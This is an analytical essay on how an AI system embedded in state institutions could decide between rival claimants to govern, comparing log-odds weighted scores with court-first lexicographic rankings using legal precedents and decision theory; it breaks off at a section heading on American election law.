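# Weighted scoring and ranking rules for deciding between rival claims to govern

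## Four signals of who governs, and two ways to combine them

Two people or bodies sometimes claim the right to govern the same place at the same time. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) describes two men who each call themselves president of Ethiopia's Tigray region. One is a general appointed with the federal government's approval to serve until the region can hold elections. The other chairs the party that governed Tigray for decades. Each is a claimant, meaning a person or body that says it is the lawful government and faces a rival who says the same.

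When rivals claim to govern, whether someone who works for the state has disobeyed the government depends on which rival is the government. Myanmar's ambassador to the United Nations, Kyaw Moe Tun, has been in this position since the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. The military-backed government says it dismissed him that month for failing to follow instructions, and in September 2026 it announced that it had revoked his status, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy Kyaw* (2026). He has kept his seat and represents the National Unity Government, which a committee of elected parliamentarians announced after the coup.

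An AI system inside a ministry, a central bank or an army could end up in the same position. Suppose one claimant orders the central bank to release its foreign reserves and the other orders it to freeze them. The system that executes the payments cannot do both. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper on how small groups could use AI to seize power, explains why the choice matters. Even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power through society, but AI systems could replace those people and answer to a single person. A system with no rule for disputes will in practice obey whoever holds the passwords.

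The designer therefore needs a way to combine the evidence about who is entitled to rule before the dispute begins. A weighted score gives each piece of evidence a weight and adds up the weights on each side, while a ranking rule puts the evidence in a fixed order and decides by the highest item alone. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two for this use. The evidence for comparing them comes from decision theory, election law, the law of recognition, World Bank practice and research on AI and law.

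### The four signals

A signal is an observable fact that bears on which claimant is entitled to govern. Four of them recur in disputes of this kind.

A **court ruling** is a decision by the country's own competent court on who won or who holds office. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, President Laurent Gbagbo lost an election and appealed to the Constitutional Council, which annulled the results.

**Certification** is the formal declaration of an election result by the official or commission responsible for it. In the same Ivorian election, the electoral commission had affirmed that the challenger, Alassane Ouattara, won, so two domestic institutions contradicted each other.

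**Recognition** means that other states or international organisations treat a claimant as the government. Each state decides for itself, and most prefer not to announce their decision publicly. In early December 2026, DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported that the ambassador would stay. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement from 191 organisations, welcomed the General Assembly's decision as a public rejection of the military leader's attempts to gain legitimacy. In a 1970 memorandum, the UN's lawyers took a narrower view of such decisions, describing the examination of credentials as a procedural matter that does not affect the status of governments.

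**Effective control** is actual command of territory, ministries and armed forces. No institution issues this signal, so someone has to observe and report it. The Levant Files' *Who Governs Sudan If Washington Recognises Neither Side?* (2026) describes a current example, in which an army-led administration runs ministries, deals with foreign governments and occupies Sudan's UN seat, while other armed groups hold other parts of the territory. In September 2026 the US State Department said that neither the army nor its paramilitary rival represented "legitimate, constitutional governance for Sudan".

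International lawyers have long argued about how the last two signals relate to the constitution. In *Identifying Governments in International Law*, Pavlopoulos (2025) writes that until the end of the 1980s, a claimant generally counted as the government if it had effective control and was not a puppet, a standard described as "independence and control" in the 1923 Tinoco arbitral award. He reads state practice since the early 1990s as showing that control is no longer enough against an independent rival with a valid claim under the existing constitution. In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, states generally accepted Ouattara although Gbagbo held control. Pavlopoulos treats recognition mainly as evidence of who governs, though he regards general recognition as conclusive in effect. He acknowledges that most of the other essays in the same symposium give control more importance than he does.

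That body of law determines who may speak for a state abroad. An official inside the state, human or artificial, must also follow domestic law, under which a court ruling or a certificate may count for more than the opinion of foreign governments. So a designer cannot simply copy the international lawyers' order of priority.

### An invented country

Suppose a country has just held a presidential election. The electoral commission has certified claimant A as the winner, most foreign governments recognize A as president, and A has effective control of the ministries and the army. The supreme court, however, has ruled that claimant B won. Both now send instructions to the central bank.

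A ranking rule that puts the court first returns B. A weighted score may well return A, because the other three signals favor A. We have to write out both rules to see exactly when their results differ.

The signals have a fixed order: (1) court ruling, (2) certification, (3) recognition and (4) effective control. Signal *i* has the value *sᵢ* = +1 if it points to A, −1 if it points to B, and 0 if it points to neither, for example because the court has not ruled yet.

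The weighted score gives each signal a positive weight *wᵢ* and computes

*S* = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + *w₃s₃* + *w₄s₄*.

The output is A if *S* is above zero and B if *S* is below zero. Şimşek states the same rule in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* for any choice between two options, such as which of two houses will bring the better return. If the sum is zero, Şimşek's version chooses at random, which may be acceptable for houses but would be a poor way to decide who controls a central bank.

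The ranking rule goes down the list and stops at the first signal that is not zero, which alone determines the output. Philosophers and economists call this lexical or lexicographic priority, because a dictionary also orders words by the first letter on which they differ. Psychologists call a version of it "Take The Best". *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) breaks it into three steps: look up the most valid cue, stop if it separates the two options, and choose the option it favours. Otherwise the procedure moves to the next cue, and it guesses if no cues are left. A cue's validity is the share of correct inferences it has produced in past cases where it separated the options. For a government dispute, a constitution could set the order instead.

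The table applies two sets of weights to the invented country. The first set falls gently from the court ruling downwards, the second steeply.

| Signal | Points to | Value | Gentle weights | Steep weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | B | −1 | 4 | 8 |
| Certification | A | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| Recognition | A | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective control | A | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum *S* | | | +2, so A | −1, so B |

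Both columns are weighted scores, and both put the court first. Yet the steep one gives the same answer as the ranking rule.

### Why a ranking is a score with steep weights

The two designs agree in the last column because each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, as with 8, 4, 2, 1. Let signal *k* be the first one that is not zero. The signals before it add nothing to *S*. The signals after it can add or subtract at most the sum of their own weights, which is smaller than *wₖ*, so they can shrink the lead that signal *k* gives to one side but cannot reverse it. *S* therefore has the same sign as *sₖ*, which is the answer of the ranking rule. If every signal is zero, neither design favours anyone.

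The converse also holds. Suppose a score agrees with the ranking in every possible case, including the one where signal *k* points to A, all later signals point to B and all earlier ones point to neither. The ranking returns A in that case, so *wₖ* must exceed the sum of the later weights. A score therefore reproduces the ranking in all cases if and only if each weight exceeds the sum of all later weights.

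Gigerenzer and colleagues state the first half of this result as a theorem, with the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 as their example, and credit the proof to two members of their group, Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage. Such weights are called "noncompensatory" because no combination of lower signals can outweigh a higher one. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020), a paper on statistical learning, likewise represents Take The Best by weights that are powers of two.

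The choice between the designs is therefore one of degree. The plain vote, or "Tallying", is at one end and gives every signal the same weight. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) lists it with Take The Best and the weighted sum as one of three standard models of how people decide. In the invented country, A wins a plain vote by three to one. If each weight is a fixed multiple of the next one down, a multiple of 1 produces a plain vote. With four signals, the score always gives the same result as the ranking once the multiple passes about 1.84, and a multiple of 2 is enough for any number of signals.

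Anyone who defends the ranking is therefore claiming that a court ruling should outweigh certification, recognition and control combined. Anyone who defends a score with more even weights denies this, and must explain where the weights come from. The two sides also disagree about whether the weights may change. A ranking, as usually described, fixes them in advance, whereas the operator of a score could lower the court's weight during the dispute, for example after one claimant has replaced the judges.

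### How often the two designs disagree

Four signals with three possible values each can form 81 patterns. The gentle weights in the table give the same result as the ranking in 71 of them. In six, the score is tied but the ranking produces a winner. In the other four, the two methods produce opposite winners. In all four, the court ruling favors one claimant, certification and recognition favor the other, and control either favors the same claimant as certification and recognition or favors neither. The invented country is one of these four cases.

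Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 is one of the ties, with each claimant scoring 5. Gbagbo had the Constitutional Council (4) and effective control (1), and Ouattara had certification (3) and recognition (2). A court-first ranking would have picked Gbagbo, whom most of the world rejected.

Şimşek found a similar degree of overlap in real data. Across 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, business and sport, reduced to yes-or-no attributes, on average only 17% of the fitted linear rules had weights steep enough to be equivalent to a ranking. Even so, the first attribute that separated two options gave the same answer as the full sum in 93% of comparisons on average. That figure may not carry over to politics, because Şimşek compared ordinary pairs of objects, most of which had little conflict between attributes. Rival governments tend to last where the signals conflict, so the patterns that were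 rare in the count above may be common in practice.

### What the coding leaves out

The proof depends on signals that take only the values +1, −1 and 0, but real signals come in degrees. Ninety states may recognise A and eighty-five B, or one army may hold slightly more territory than the other. If a ranking used the raw numbers, a lead of five states would override everything below recognition on the list. According to *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021), the main weakness of ranking rules is what they prescribe when the top attribute differs only marginally, and they have merit where marginal differences do not arise. The paper also describes a remedy that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, in which the top attribute decides only if the difference exceeds a set threshold.

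With three-valued signals, that threshold becomes part of the coding. Someone has to decide how large a majority of states changes recognition from 0 to +1, and this decision can matter as much as the weights. Myanmar was hard to code in the first half of 2021, when an envoy of the ousted government represented the country at the General Assembly and an envoy of the junta represented it at the Human Rights Council. A coder could defend 0 for that period, or a value in favour of the ousted government on the ground that the Assembly is the more important body.

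A strict ranking also requires that no two signals be equally important. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (2014) makes this point about Take The Best and offers related rules that allow equally important signals. A score allows them too, since two signals can have the same weight.

### The third output

Either design can output A, B or **hold**, which means the system takes no irreversible step for either claimant. On hold, the central bank's system would keep paying pensions and salaries, but would not release the reserves to A or give B the power to move them.

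A hold is the natural output when no signal favors either side or when the score is exactly zero. A designer may also want a hold in close cases, mainly because some mistakes cannot be undone, and could require the size of *S* to exceed some margin before the system acts. The two designs are then no longer fully equivalent, because their equivalence covers only the sign of *S*, not its size. Weights of 8, 4, 2, 1 and weights of 800, 4, 2, 1 express the same ranking, but in the invented country the first set gives B a lead of 1 and the second a lead of 793. If the system needs a lead of at least 3 to act, it holds under the first set and obeys B under the second.

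## The case for weighing all the signals in one score

Each of the four signals can be wrong. A president may have appointed the judges who rule on the election. An electoral commission can certify a forged count, foreign governments can favor the claimant who suits them, and an army can hold the capital for someone who lost the election. A ranking rule uses the highest-ranked signal available and ignores the rest, even when they all conflict with it. The case for a weighted score is that the lower-ranked signals also contain information, and a designer who wants to minimize mistakes should use it.

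Decision theorists have a precise version of this argument. It also yields the size of the weights, which were arbitrary in the invented country.

### Deriving the weights

The reliability of a signal, written *p*, is the probability that it points to the claimant who is in fact entitled to govern. Suppose a designer knows *p* for every signal and makes three assumptions:

- Equal priors: before any signal arrives, A and B are equally likely to be entitled.
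- Equal error costs: obeying A when B is entitled is exactly as bad as obeying B when A is entitled.
- Independence: given who is entitled, an error in one signal makes an error in another neither more nor less likely.

Bayes' rule determines how far each signal should move the odds. A signal of reliability *p* points to A with probability *p* if A is entitled, and with probability 1 − *p* if B is entitled. A signal for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a signal for B divides them by the same factor. For a court with a reliability of 0.90, the factor is 0.90/0.10 = 9. Because the signals are independent, we can multiply their factors together. The odds start at 1 to 1, so A ends up more probable than B if the factors on A's side have the larger product. Both mistakes are equally bad, so the system should obey the claimant more likely to be entitled.

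Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

*S* = *s₁* ln(*p₁*/(1 − *p₁*)) + … + *s₄* ln(*p₄*/(1 − *p₄*))

This is the weighted score, with each weight equal to the log-odds of the signal being right. A signal that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight because it is evidence for the other side. The size of *S* also gives the probability that A is entitled, which is *e^S*/(1 + *e^S*).

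Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), using a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments as one example. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that no other rule makes fewer errors. For any pattern of signals, a rule must answer A or B, and each answer is right in one of the two possible situations and wrong in the other. The log-odds score always picks the answer that is right in the more probable situation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the same result for combining the answers of several language models, and adds that equally reliable sources should have equal votes.

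### The invented country again

The table applies these weights to the invented country, where the court ruled for B and every other signal favors A. The reliabilities are assumed for this example because nobody has measured them.

| Signal | Points to | Reliability | Factor | Weight | Contribution to *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | B | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | −2.20 |
| Certification | A | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | +1.39 |
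| Recognition | A | 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | +1.10 |
| Effective control | A | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | +0.41 |
| Sum (before rounding) | | | | | +0.69, so A |

The three signals for A have a combined factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, against 9 for the court, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of A. The score therefore gives A, whereas a court-first ranking gives B, even though the court is by far the most reliable of the four signals in this example.

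With these figures, the court and any one other signal outweigh the remaining two. The closest case is the court and control against certification and recognition, where the factors are 13.5 and 12. Only the other three signals together can outweigh the court. When all four signals are available, there are 16 possible patterns, and the two designs disagree only in the two where the court favors one claimant and the other three signals favor the other.

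The designs disagree a little more often when some signals favor neither claimant. If nobody has clear control, certification and recognition together (12) outweigh the court ruling (9). If the court has not ruled, recognition and control together (4.5) narrowly outweigh certification (4). The designs produce opposite winners in six of the 81 patterns.

The court should decide alone only if its factor exceeds 18, the combined factor of the other three signals. That requires a reliability above 18/19, or about 0.947. Anyone who accepts the other figures but wants the court to decide alone must believe that it errs in fewer than one dispute in nineteen.

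The following figures compare the score with the other rules by the share of disputes in which each picks the right claimant to obey, if the assumptions hold and each of the four signals favors a claimant.

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain vote, with a coin toss to break ties | 86.4% |
| Court-first ranking | 90.0% |
| Log-odds score without effective control | 91.5% |
| Log-odds score with all four signals | 91.8% |

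The court disagrees with all three other signals in 5.4% of disputes. The score is right in two thirds of those and the ranking in one third, so across all disputes the score is right 1.8 percentage points more often and makes almost a fifth fewer mistakes. However, the plain vote does worse than the court alone, so using every signal helps only if the weights are roughly right.

### Relaxing the assumptions

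Two of the three assumptions are easy to drop. Dietrich points out in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that the priors and how bad each error would be don't affect the weights, only the threshold that *S* must pass. Suppose that wrongly obeying A would be three times as bad as wrongly obeying B, perhaps because A intends to move the reserves abroad. Odds of 2 to 1 on A are then too low, and the system should obey B. The same reasoning gives a principled margin for holding. If holding is a fifth as bad as obeying the wrong claimant, the system should act only when one claimant is more than 80% likely to be entitled, which means that *S* must be above 1.39 or below −1.39. In the invented country *S* is within that margin, so the system would hold.

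A signal can also be more reliable in one direction than in the other, which matters a good deal for courts. Suppose a court rules for the incumbent in 95% of the disputes in which the incumbent is entitled, and in 40% of those in which the challenger is entitled. A ruling for the incumbent then has a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a ruling for the challenger has a factor of 0.60/0.05, or 12. Dietrich's general formula covers this case because it bases each weight on how probable the signal would be under one hypothesis compared with the other.

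Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 shows the difference, because the Constitutional Council sided with the sitting president, Gbagbo. With the reliabilities in the table, the Council's ruling and Gbagbo's control outweigh Ouattara's certification and recognition by 13.5 to 12. The score agrees with the ranking, but gives Gbagbo only a 53% chance of being entitled to govern. If we assume the Council leans towards incumbents in the proportions just given, the score favors Ouattara by more than 3 to 1. A ranking that puts the court first would still favor Gbagbo, because it gives a ruling the same force whichever side it helps.

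Dietrich's formula also works with signals that come in degrees, so a score doesn't need the recognition threshold that a ranking does. Recognition of A by a narrow majority of states would be almost as likely if B were entitled to govern as if A were, so its weight is close to zero, while near-unanimous recognition may have a large weight.

The argument for a score can also rest on a weaker principle than minimizing errors. Under Dietrich's principle of Epistemic Monotonicity, a rule that answers A on some evidence should still answer A on any evidence that makes A more probable. With independent signals, only rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold satisfy this principle. Under the reliabilities above, the court-first ranking violates it. If only the court favors A, the ranking picks A, who has a one-third probability of being entitled. If only the court favors B, that probability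 rises to two thirds, but the ranking picks B. Different priors would change both probabilities but not which is higher. A defender of the ranking must therefore reject the reliabilities, the independence of the signals, or the aim of finding the claimant who is probably entitled.

With more than two claimants, agreement between signals becomes stronger evidence, because sources that err independently would usually pick different people. *Beyond Majority Voting* covers this case and assumes that a mistaken source is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. If we add a third claimant to the invented country, the probability that A is entitled rises from 67% to 88%, and the court would need a reliability above 0.986 to prevail alone. The assumption of evenly spread errors is doubtful here, though, because foreign governments that choose wrongly will probably choose the same strongman.

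### Weighing in law

Lawyers who have to identify a foreign government already look at several signals together. In January 1991 the Republic of Somalia bought a cargo of rice, but the ship could not unload in Mogadishu because of the fighting that followed the overthrow of President Siad Barre. An English court came to hold about $2.35 million from the sale of the rice. Solicitors for an interim government asked for $2 million of it, urgently needed to fight famine. An international conference in Djibouti had nominated that government's president, but its prime minister was working from a hotel in Riyadh.

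Until 1980 the judge could have asked the Foreign Office which government Britain recognized, and its answer would have been decisive. Britain then stopped recognizing governments formally, so in 1992 the Queen's Bench Division, in *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A. and Others*, had to work out a test of its own. Mr Justice Hobhouse listed four factors:

- whether the claimant is the constitutional government;
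- the degree, nature and stability of the administrative control that it exercises over the territory;
- whether the British government has dealings with it, and of what kind;
- "in marginal cases", the extent of its international recognition.

The interim government failed on the first three, and its support from other states and the United Nations could not make up for that. Hobhouse ordered that the money stay in court, which amounts to a hold.

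The judgment, reported in 1993, supports the view that no single fact should settle the matter, but it gives less support to adding the facts up. Hobhouse assigned no weights, and recognition counts only when the other factors leave the case close, as in a ranking that uses recognition only to break near-ties. How much control matters also depends on the claimant. According to the judgment, a constitutional government may keep its status for a time after losing control, but an insurgent regime must establish control before it can count as a government. A score with one fixed weight for control cannot reflect that difference.

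The United Nations considered a list of factors in 1950 and rejected it. *Recognition by the United Nations* (1950), a General Assembly committee report, describes the proposals. Cuba proposed four tests: effective authority over the territory, the general consent of the population, ability and willingness to meet international obligations, and respect for human rights. The United Kingdom preferred something closer to a single test, under which a government would represent its country if it had lasting control of nearly all the territory and most of the people obeyed it. A sub-committee then drafted a compromise with three factors: control together with popular acceptance, willingness to carry out obligations under the UN Charter, and how far the authority arose from processes inside the country. Egypt moved to delete the list, and the committee agreed by 27 votes to 13, with 14 abstentions.

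The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 396(V), *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950), by 36 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. The resolution recommends that the UN consider rival claims in the light of the Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case".

So governments were willing to weigh rival claims case by case but would not name the factors in advance, let alone their weights. An assembly of diplomats can work with such a text, but anyone writing a program has to specify which circumstances count and by how much. The World Bank's policy does list factors, but it gives them no numerical weights. Legal practice is therefore a precedent for considering several signals, but not for combining them in a formula.

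### Signals that copy one another

The assumption most likely to fail is that the signals are independent. Recognition often follows control. Talmon (1999), in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, reports that legal writers regularly equate being the government with controlling the territory. In 1980, Britain said it would decide how to deal with regimes that came to power unconstitutionally by assessing whether they controlled the territory and seemed likely to keep it. If other states do the same, their recognition mostly reflects the fact that one side holds the capital, and a score that adds recognition to control counts that fact twice. Foreign governments may also rely on the electoral commission's certificate when they decide whom to congratulate.

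A moderate overlap is enough to change the answer in the invented country. If certification and recognition are independent, they are both wrong in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of disputes and both right in 60%, so their agreement has a factor of 60/5 = 12. If many foreign governments instead trust the certificate, each signal can keep its own reliability while the two are wrong together more often. Suppose they are both wrong in 11% of disputes. They are then both right in 66%, and their agreement has a factor of only 6. With control's 1.5, the total for A is 9, the same as the court's. The correlation between the two signals' errors is then only about 0.35, and any greater overlap makes B the more probable claimant, which is also the ranking's result.

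Overlap can also inflate the evidence for the court's side. Suppose one president appointed both the judges and the electoral commissioners, and the commission errs whenever the court does. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by 8 instead of 36. The two signals still outweigh recognition and control, but the probability that they are right falls from 89% to 64%, which may be too low to justify releasing a country's reserves.

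Research on language models shows that ignoring such overlap can reduce accuracy. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, asked six models to judge whether passages were relevant to a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct. Models that share training data tend to share mistakes. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right in 82%, 72% and 61% of cases on the three tasks, while the best method that modeled the overlap reached 90%, 79% and 68%. The paper also proves that, even when every judge is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence can keep getting a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges vote, while the best rule's error rate shrinks towards zero.

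The same paper offers a partial remedy. If the pattern of overlap is the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted score, but with corrected weights. If the pattern depends on which answer is true, the rule also needs a term for each pair of signals, or six extra terms for four signals. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated their corrections from 1,000 to 3,000 examples per task. Nobody has a comparable set of disputes over government, so a designer would have to guess the corrections as well as the weights.

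*Robust priors for regularized regression* explains that Take The Best, a ranking rule, also ignores correlation, because it judges each cue separately when ordering the cues. But a ranking never adds signals together, so it cannot count the same fact twice.

### Reliabilities that nobody has measured

The derivation assumed that the designer knows each source's reliability. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the designer has to estimate reliabilities from past cases, no rule is best for every possible set of reliabilities. The obvious method is to calculate the share of past cases each source got right and put that share into the log-odds formula. In simulations with five sources whose true reliabilities were drawn at random, this method needed about 60 past cases per source, on average, before it did better than a cruder rule that weights each source by its share minus one half.

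Sixty disputes is a large number. Talmon counts about 75 authorities in exile that claimed to be governments during the twentieth century, from the Allied governments in wartime London to the Western Saharan republic proclaimed in 1976. A record of that kind provides little evidence about one country's supreme court, which may never have decided such a dispute.

With so few cases, estimating a source's reliability from its past success rate can accidentally turn a score into a ranking. If a court has been right in all three of its past disputes, its estimated reliability is 100% and its weight is infinite, so it overrides every signal with a finite weight. Berend and Kontorovich also analyze a more cautious formula that starts from a prior belief about each source. If every reliability is initially equally likely, a source that was right in *k* of *m* cases gets the weight ln((*k* + 1)/(*m*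 − *k* + 1)). The court with three correct rulings out of three then gets a weight of 1.39, equivalent to a reliability of 0.80. A court would need 18 correct rulings out of 18 to outweigh the other three signals in the invented country.

Counting correct rulings also requires knowing who was entitled to govern. Most people would say the Constitutional Council was wrong in Côte d'Ivoire, but a main reason is that other states generally accepted Ouattara. If we use recognition to grade the court, recognition will always seem right. Statisticians can estimate reliabilities without knowing the truth by studying how often sources agree, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did, but this requires many cases and a correct model of how the sources overlap. Dietrich also warns that the assumption of a single correct answer is harder to defend for choices between political candidates than for questions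 such as a defendant's guilt. A dispute over who won an election may well have a correct answer, but some lawyers would add that a final ruling settles the question and is not merely evidence about it.

Recognition is especially hard to grade because it can mean two things. Talmon distinguishes a state's willingness to have relations with an authority, which is a policy choice, from its opinion on whether that authority is legally the government. Only the legal opinion is evidence of entitlement, so a designer who counts all recognition alike will mix evidence with policy. Pol Pot's government had killed a large share of Cambodia's people, yet most states kept recognizing it after Vietnam's invasion drove it out in 1979. Talmon reads this as a sign that most states preferred any government to none.

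These difficulties matter less than one might expect, because the exact weights often don't affect the result. When all four signals are available, any weights that decrease at each step from the court to control give the same answer as the ranking in 12 of the 16 patterns. The exact weights matter only when the court opposes the other three signals, or when the court and control oppose certification and recognition. In the second case, lowering the court's reliability from 0.90 to 0.88 is enough to change the winner, and no one could estimate a court's reliability that precisely, so a hold seems sensible.

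Misjudging the court's reliability also tends to hurt the score's accuracy less than the ranking's. Suppose the designer sets the weights for a court of reliability 0.90. If its true reliability is 0.95, the score is right in 94.9% of disputes and the ranking in 95%. If its true reliability is 0.80, the score is right in 85.6% and the ranking in only 80%. The score therefore protects against an overrated court while giving up little accuracy if the court is underrated, provided that the other three signals are independent and about as reliable as the designer thinks.

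One argument against weighing all the signals is that uncertainty about their reliability favors stopping early. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, proves that if an agent is uncertain enough about how far to trust its evidence, its best policy is to consult a limited number of the most valid cues. Under stronger conditions, this policy is identical to Take The Best. But the model penalizes committing too strongly to a view about one's own reliability, and the result depends on that penalty. If the only aim is to be right in a single dispute, and the uncertainties about the signals are unrelated, the designer can use each signal's expected reliability. Uncertainty then moves the weights towards zero, but it is no reason to ignore a signal that is better than chance.

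Bogdan also tested a prediction of the theory on seven language models. On questions with uncertain evidence, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, though the effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The experiment varied the length of reasoning rather than the number of outside signals, so it is at most indirect evidence about a rule that adds up four facts.

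### How much a ranking loses in ordinary data

The calculations above use invented reliabilities. The most useful evidence from real data is Şimşek's comparison of rankings with weighted sums across 51 data sets. Each had 12 to 601 objects, such as houses or athletes, with 3 to 21 attributes, and the task was to say which of two objects had the higher value on some outcome. Şimşek used regression to learn the weights and tested them only on pairs of objects that had not been used to learn them. One version of the test turned every numerical attribute into a yes-or-no attribute by splitting it at its median, and this version is the closest to signals that point to A or to B.

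In that version, the two rules agreed on 96% of pairs in the median data set and 77% in the lowest. The ranking was practically as accurate as the score in the median data set. Across all the data sets, its accuracy ranged from 79% to 104% of the score's.

The ranking did so well mainly because the attributes seldom conflicted in a way that mattered. In about half of all pairs, on average, no attribute contradicted another. In 87% of pairs, any weights that kept the attributes in the same order would have produced the same choice or a tie. In a theoretical analysis, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) similarly found that Take The Best is effective in many environments with three to five yes-or-no cues and no error. Four signals fall within that range, but disputes over government involve error.

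The ranking did less well on the original numbers. Its median agreement with the weighted sum was 85%, and in the worst data set it had barely half the score's accuracy. A designer who chooses a ranking therefore has good reason to convert each signal into a yes or no first.

These results may not carry over to rival governments, though if they did, a designer would lose little by choosing the simpler rule. Signals conflict more in political disputes. The regression was also fitted to cases whose outcomes were known, and disputes over government offer no such cases. Finally, a claimant can change the signals to win the comparison, for example by replacing a judge, which is not a concern when comparing houses by floor area.

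The rankings in the study took their order from the regression weights. Şimşek notes that the results therefore show only how well a ranking can do with the right order. They don't show how well a ranking will do if its order comes from another source. No regression can supply the order for a central bank's system, so its designer needs another reason for putting the court first.

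## The case for ranking the signals

The law can supply that reason. In many countries a constitution or a statute gives one body the final decision on who won an election, and officials must follow it even if they would have decided differently. People who defend a ranking on this ground object that a weighted score counts the supreme court's ruling as only one of four signals, although the court's job is to end the dispute.

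### Evidence and decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority because her judgment gives the patient a reason to believe something. A practical authority gives people a reason to act. If the state sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, a driver who is sure that 65 would be safe still has a duty to keep to 55.

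Recognition by foreign governments is evidence of who governs, at least when they give an honest opinion. A final ruling is binding even if the judges are wrong about who received more votes, so the central bank's staff must still obey the person they named.

The log-odds formula assumes that one claimant is entitled to govern regardless of what the court decides, and that the court identifies the right one with probability *p*. If the ruling itself determines whose orders officials must follow, it cannot be wrong about who that is. *p* is then 1, the ruling's weight is infinite, and the score becomes a ranking with the court at the top. It may still be uncertain whether the ruling is genuine and final, and whether this court had the power to issue it.

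The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of how a decision can have this effect. As McMyler summarizes it, authorities settle practical questions by giving people "pre-emptive" reasons. Such a reason combines a reason to do as directed, whatever the directive is, with a reason not to act on certain considerations for or against doing it. A central bank official who reads the ruling for B may still believe that A won more votes, but she no longer uses that belief to decide whose payment orders to carry out.

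Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007) divides Raz's theory of authority into three claims. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. It is justified to the extent that those people are more likely to do what the reasons require by following it than by judging for themselves. And its directives replace their own judgment about what to do.

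### Counting the same evidence twice

Raz argued that if a decision already reflects the reasons for and against it, anyone who weighs the decision together with those reasons counts them twice. For example, suppose the election commission certifies A, and B challenges the certificate in the supreme court. The judges examine the certificate and the tally sheets, hear the commission's lawyers and rule for B. A weighted score then subtracts the certificate's 1.39 from the court's 2.20. Since the judges already considered the certificate when they ruled, the score counts it twice.

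The size of the error depends on how much the certificate adds once the court has considered it. Suppose the court is right nine times in ten, both when it upholds a certificate and when it overturns one. (If certificates are right 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, the court overturns one in eight.) The certificate then adds nothing to the ruling, so its weight should be zero. In the invented country, recognition and control still favor A by a combined factor of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, but the court favors B by a factor of 9, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of B. The earlier calculation, which treated the signals as independent, gave the same odds in favor of A. With the correction, the score follows the court whenever the court has ruled, as the ranking does, and both are right in 90% of those disputes.

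A designer can make this correction within a score by setting the certificate's weight to zero as soon as the court rules. But this amounts to ranking the ruling above the certificate, because the certificate then counts only when there is no ruling.

The argument is weaker for the other two signals. Courts examine certificates, but they seldom ask how many foreign governments support a candidate, and an army may change sides after the ruling. Counting these facts alongside the ruling therefore doesn't count anything twice. A defender of the ranking has to exclude them on the other ground, that the law gives foreign governments and soldiers no say in who holds office.

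Raz's condition for a justified authority also causes a difficulty. With independent signals, the log-odds score was right in 91.8% of disputes and the court alone in 90%. On those figures, a system that weighed the evidence itself would do slightly better than one that deferred to the court. One reason to defer anyway is that officials also need to agree with each other. If the treasury, the army and the central bank each ran their own score, small differences in weights could lead them to obey different presidents. A court they all follow prevents this even if it knows no more than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar reason for having political authority at all, since large groups face problems that require a coordinated response and their members disagree about what it should be.

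### Hart's ranked criteria

Raz's theory explains why a decision might override the evidence, but not how officials know whose decision can do so. H. L. A. Hart answered that question in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the shared standard officials use to identify what counts as law. The term does not refer to states recognizing foreign governments.

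In a modern country the standard contains several criteria, such as a written constitution, legislation and court precedents. These can conflict, so most systems rank them. In England, for example, a statute overrides judge-made common law. Hart calls a criterion supreme if the rules it identifies remain law even when they conflict with rules identified by the other criteria. The top signal in a ranking decides between rival claimants in the same way that a supreme criterion decides between conflicting laws.

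Hart also warns against confusing subordination with derivation. The common law gives way to statute but doesn't get its force from it. An election certificate that a court can set aside is in a similar position. Until a court does so, officials can act on the certificate without waiting for a judge to approve it.

*In Defense of Hart* quotes Hart's description of the mark of a valid rule as a "conclusive affirmative indication". The US Congress uses "conclusive" the same way in its law on presidential elections.

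### A ranking in American election law

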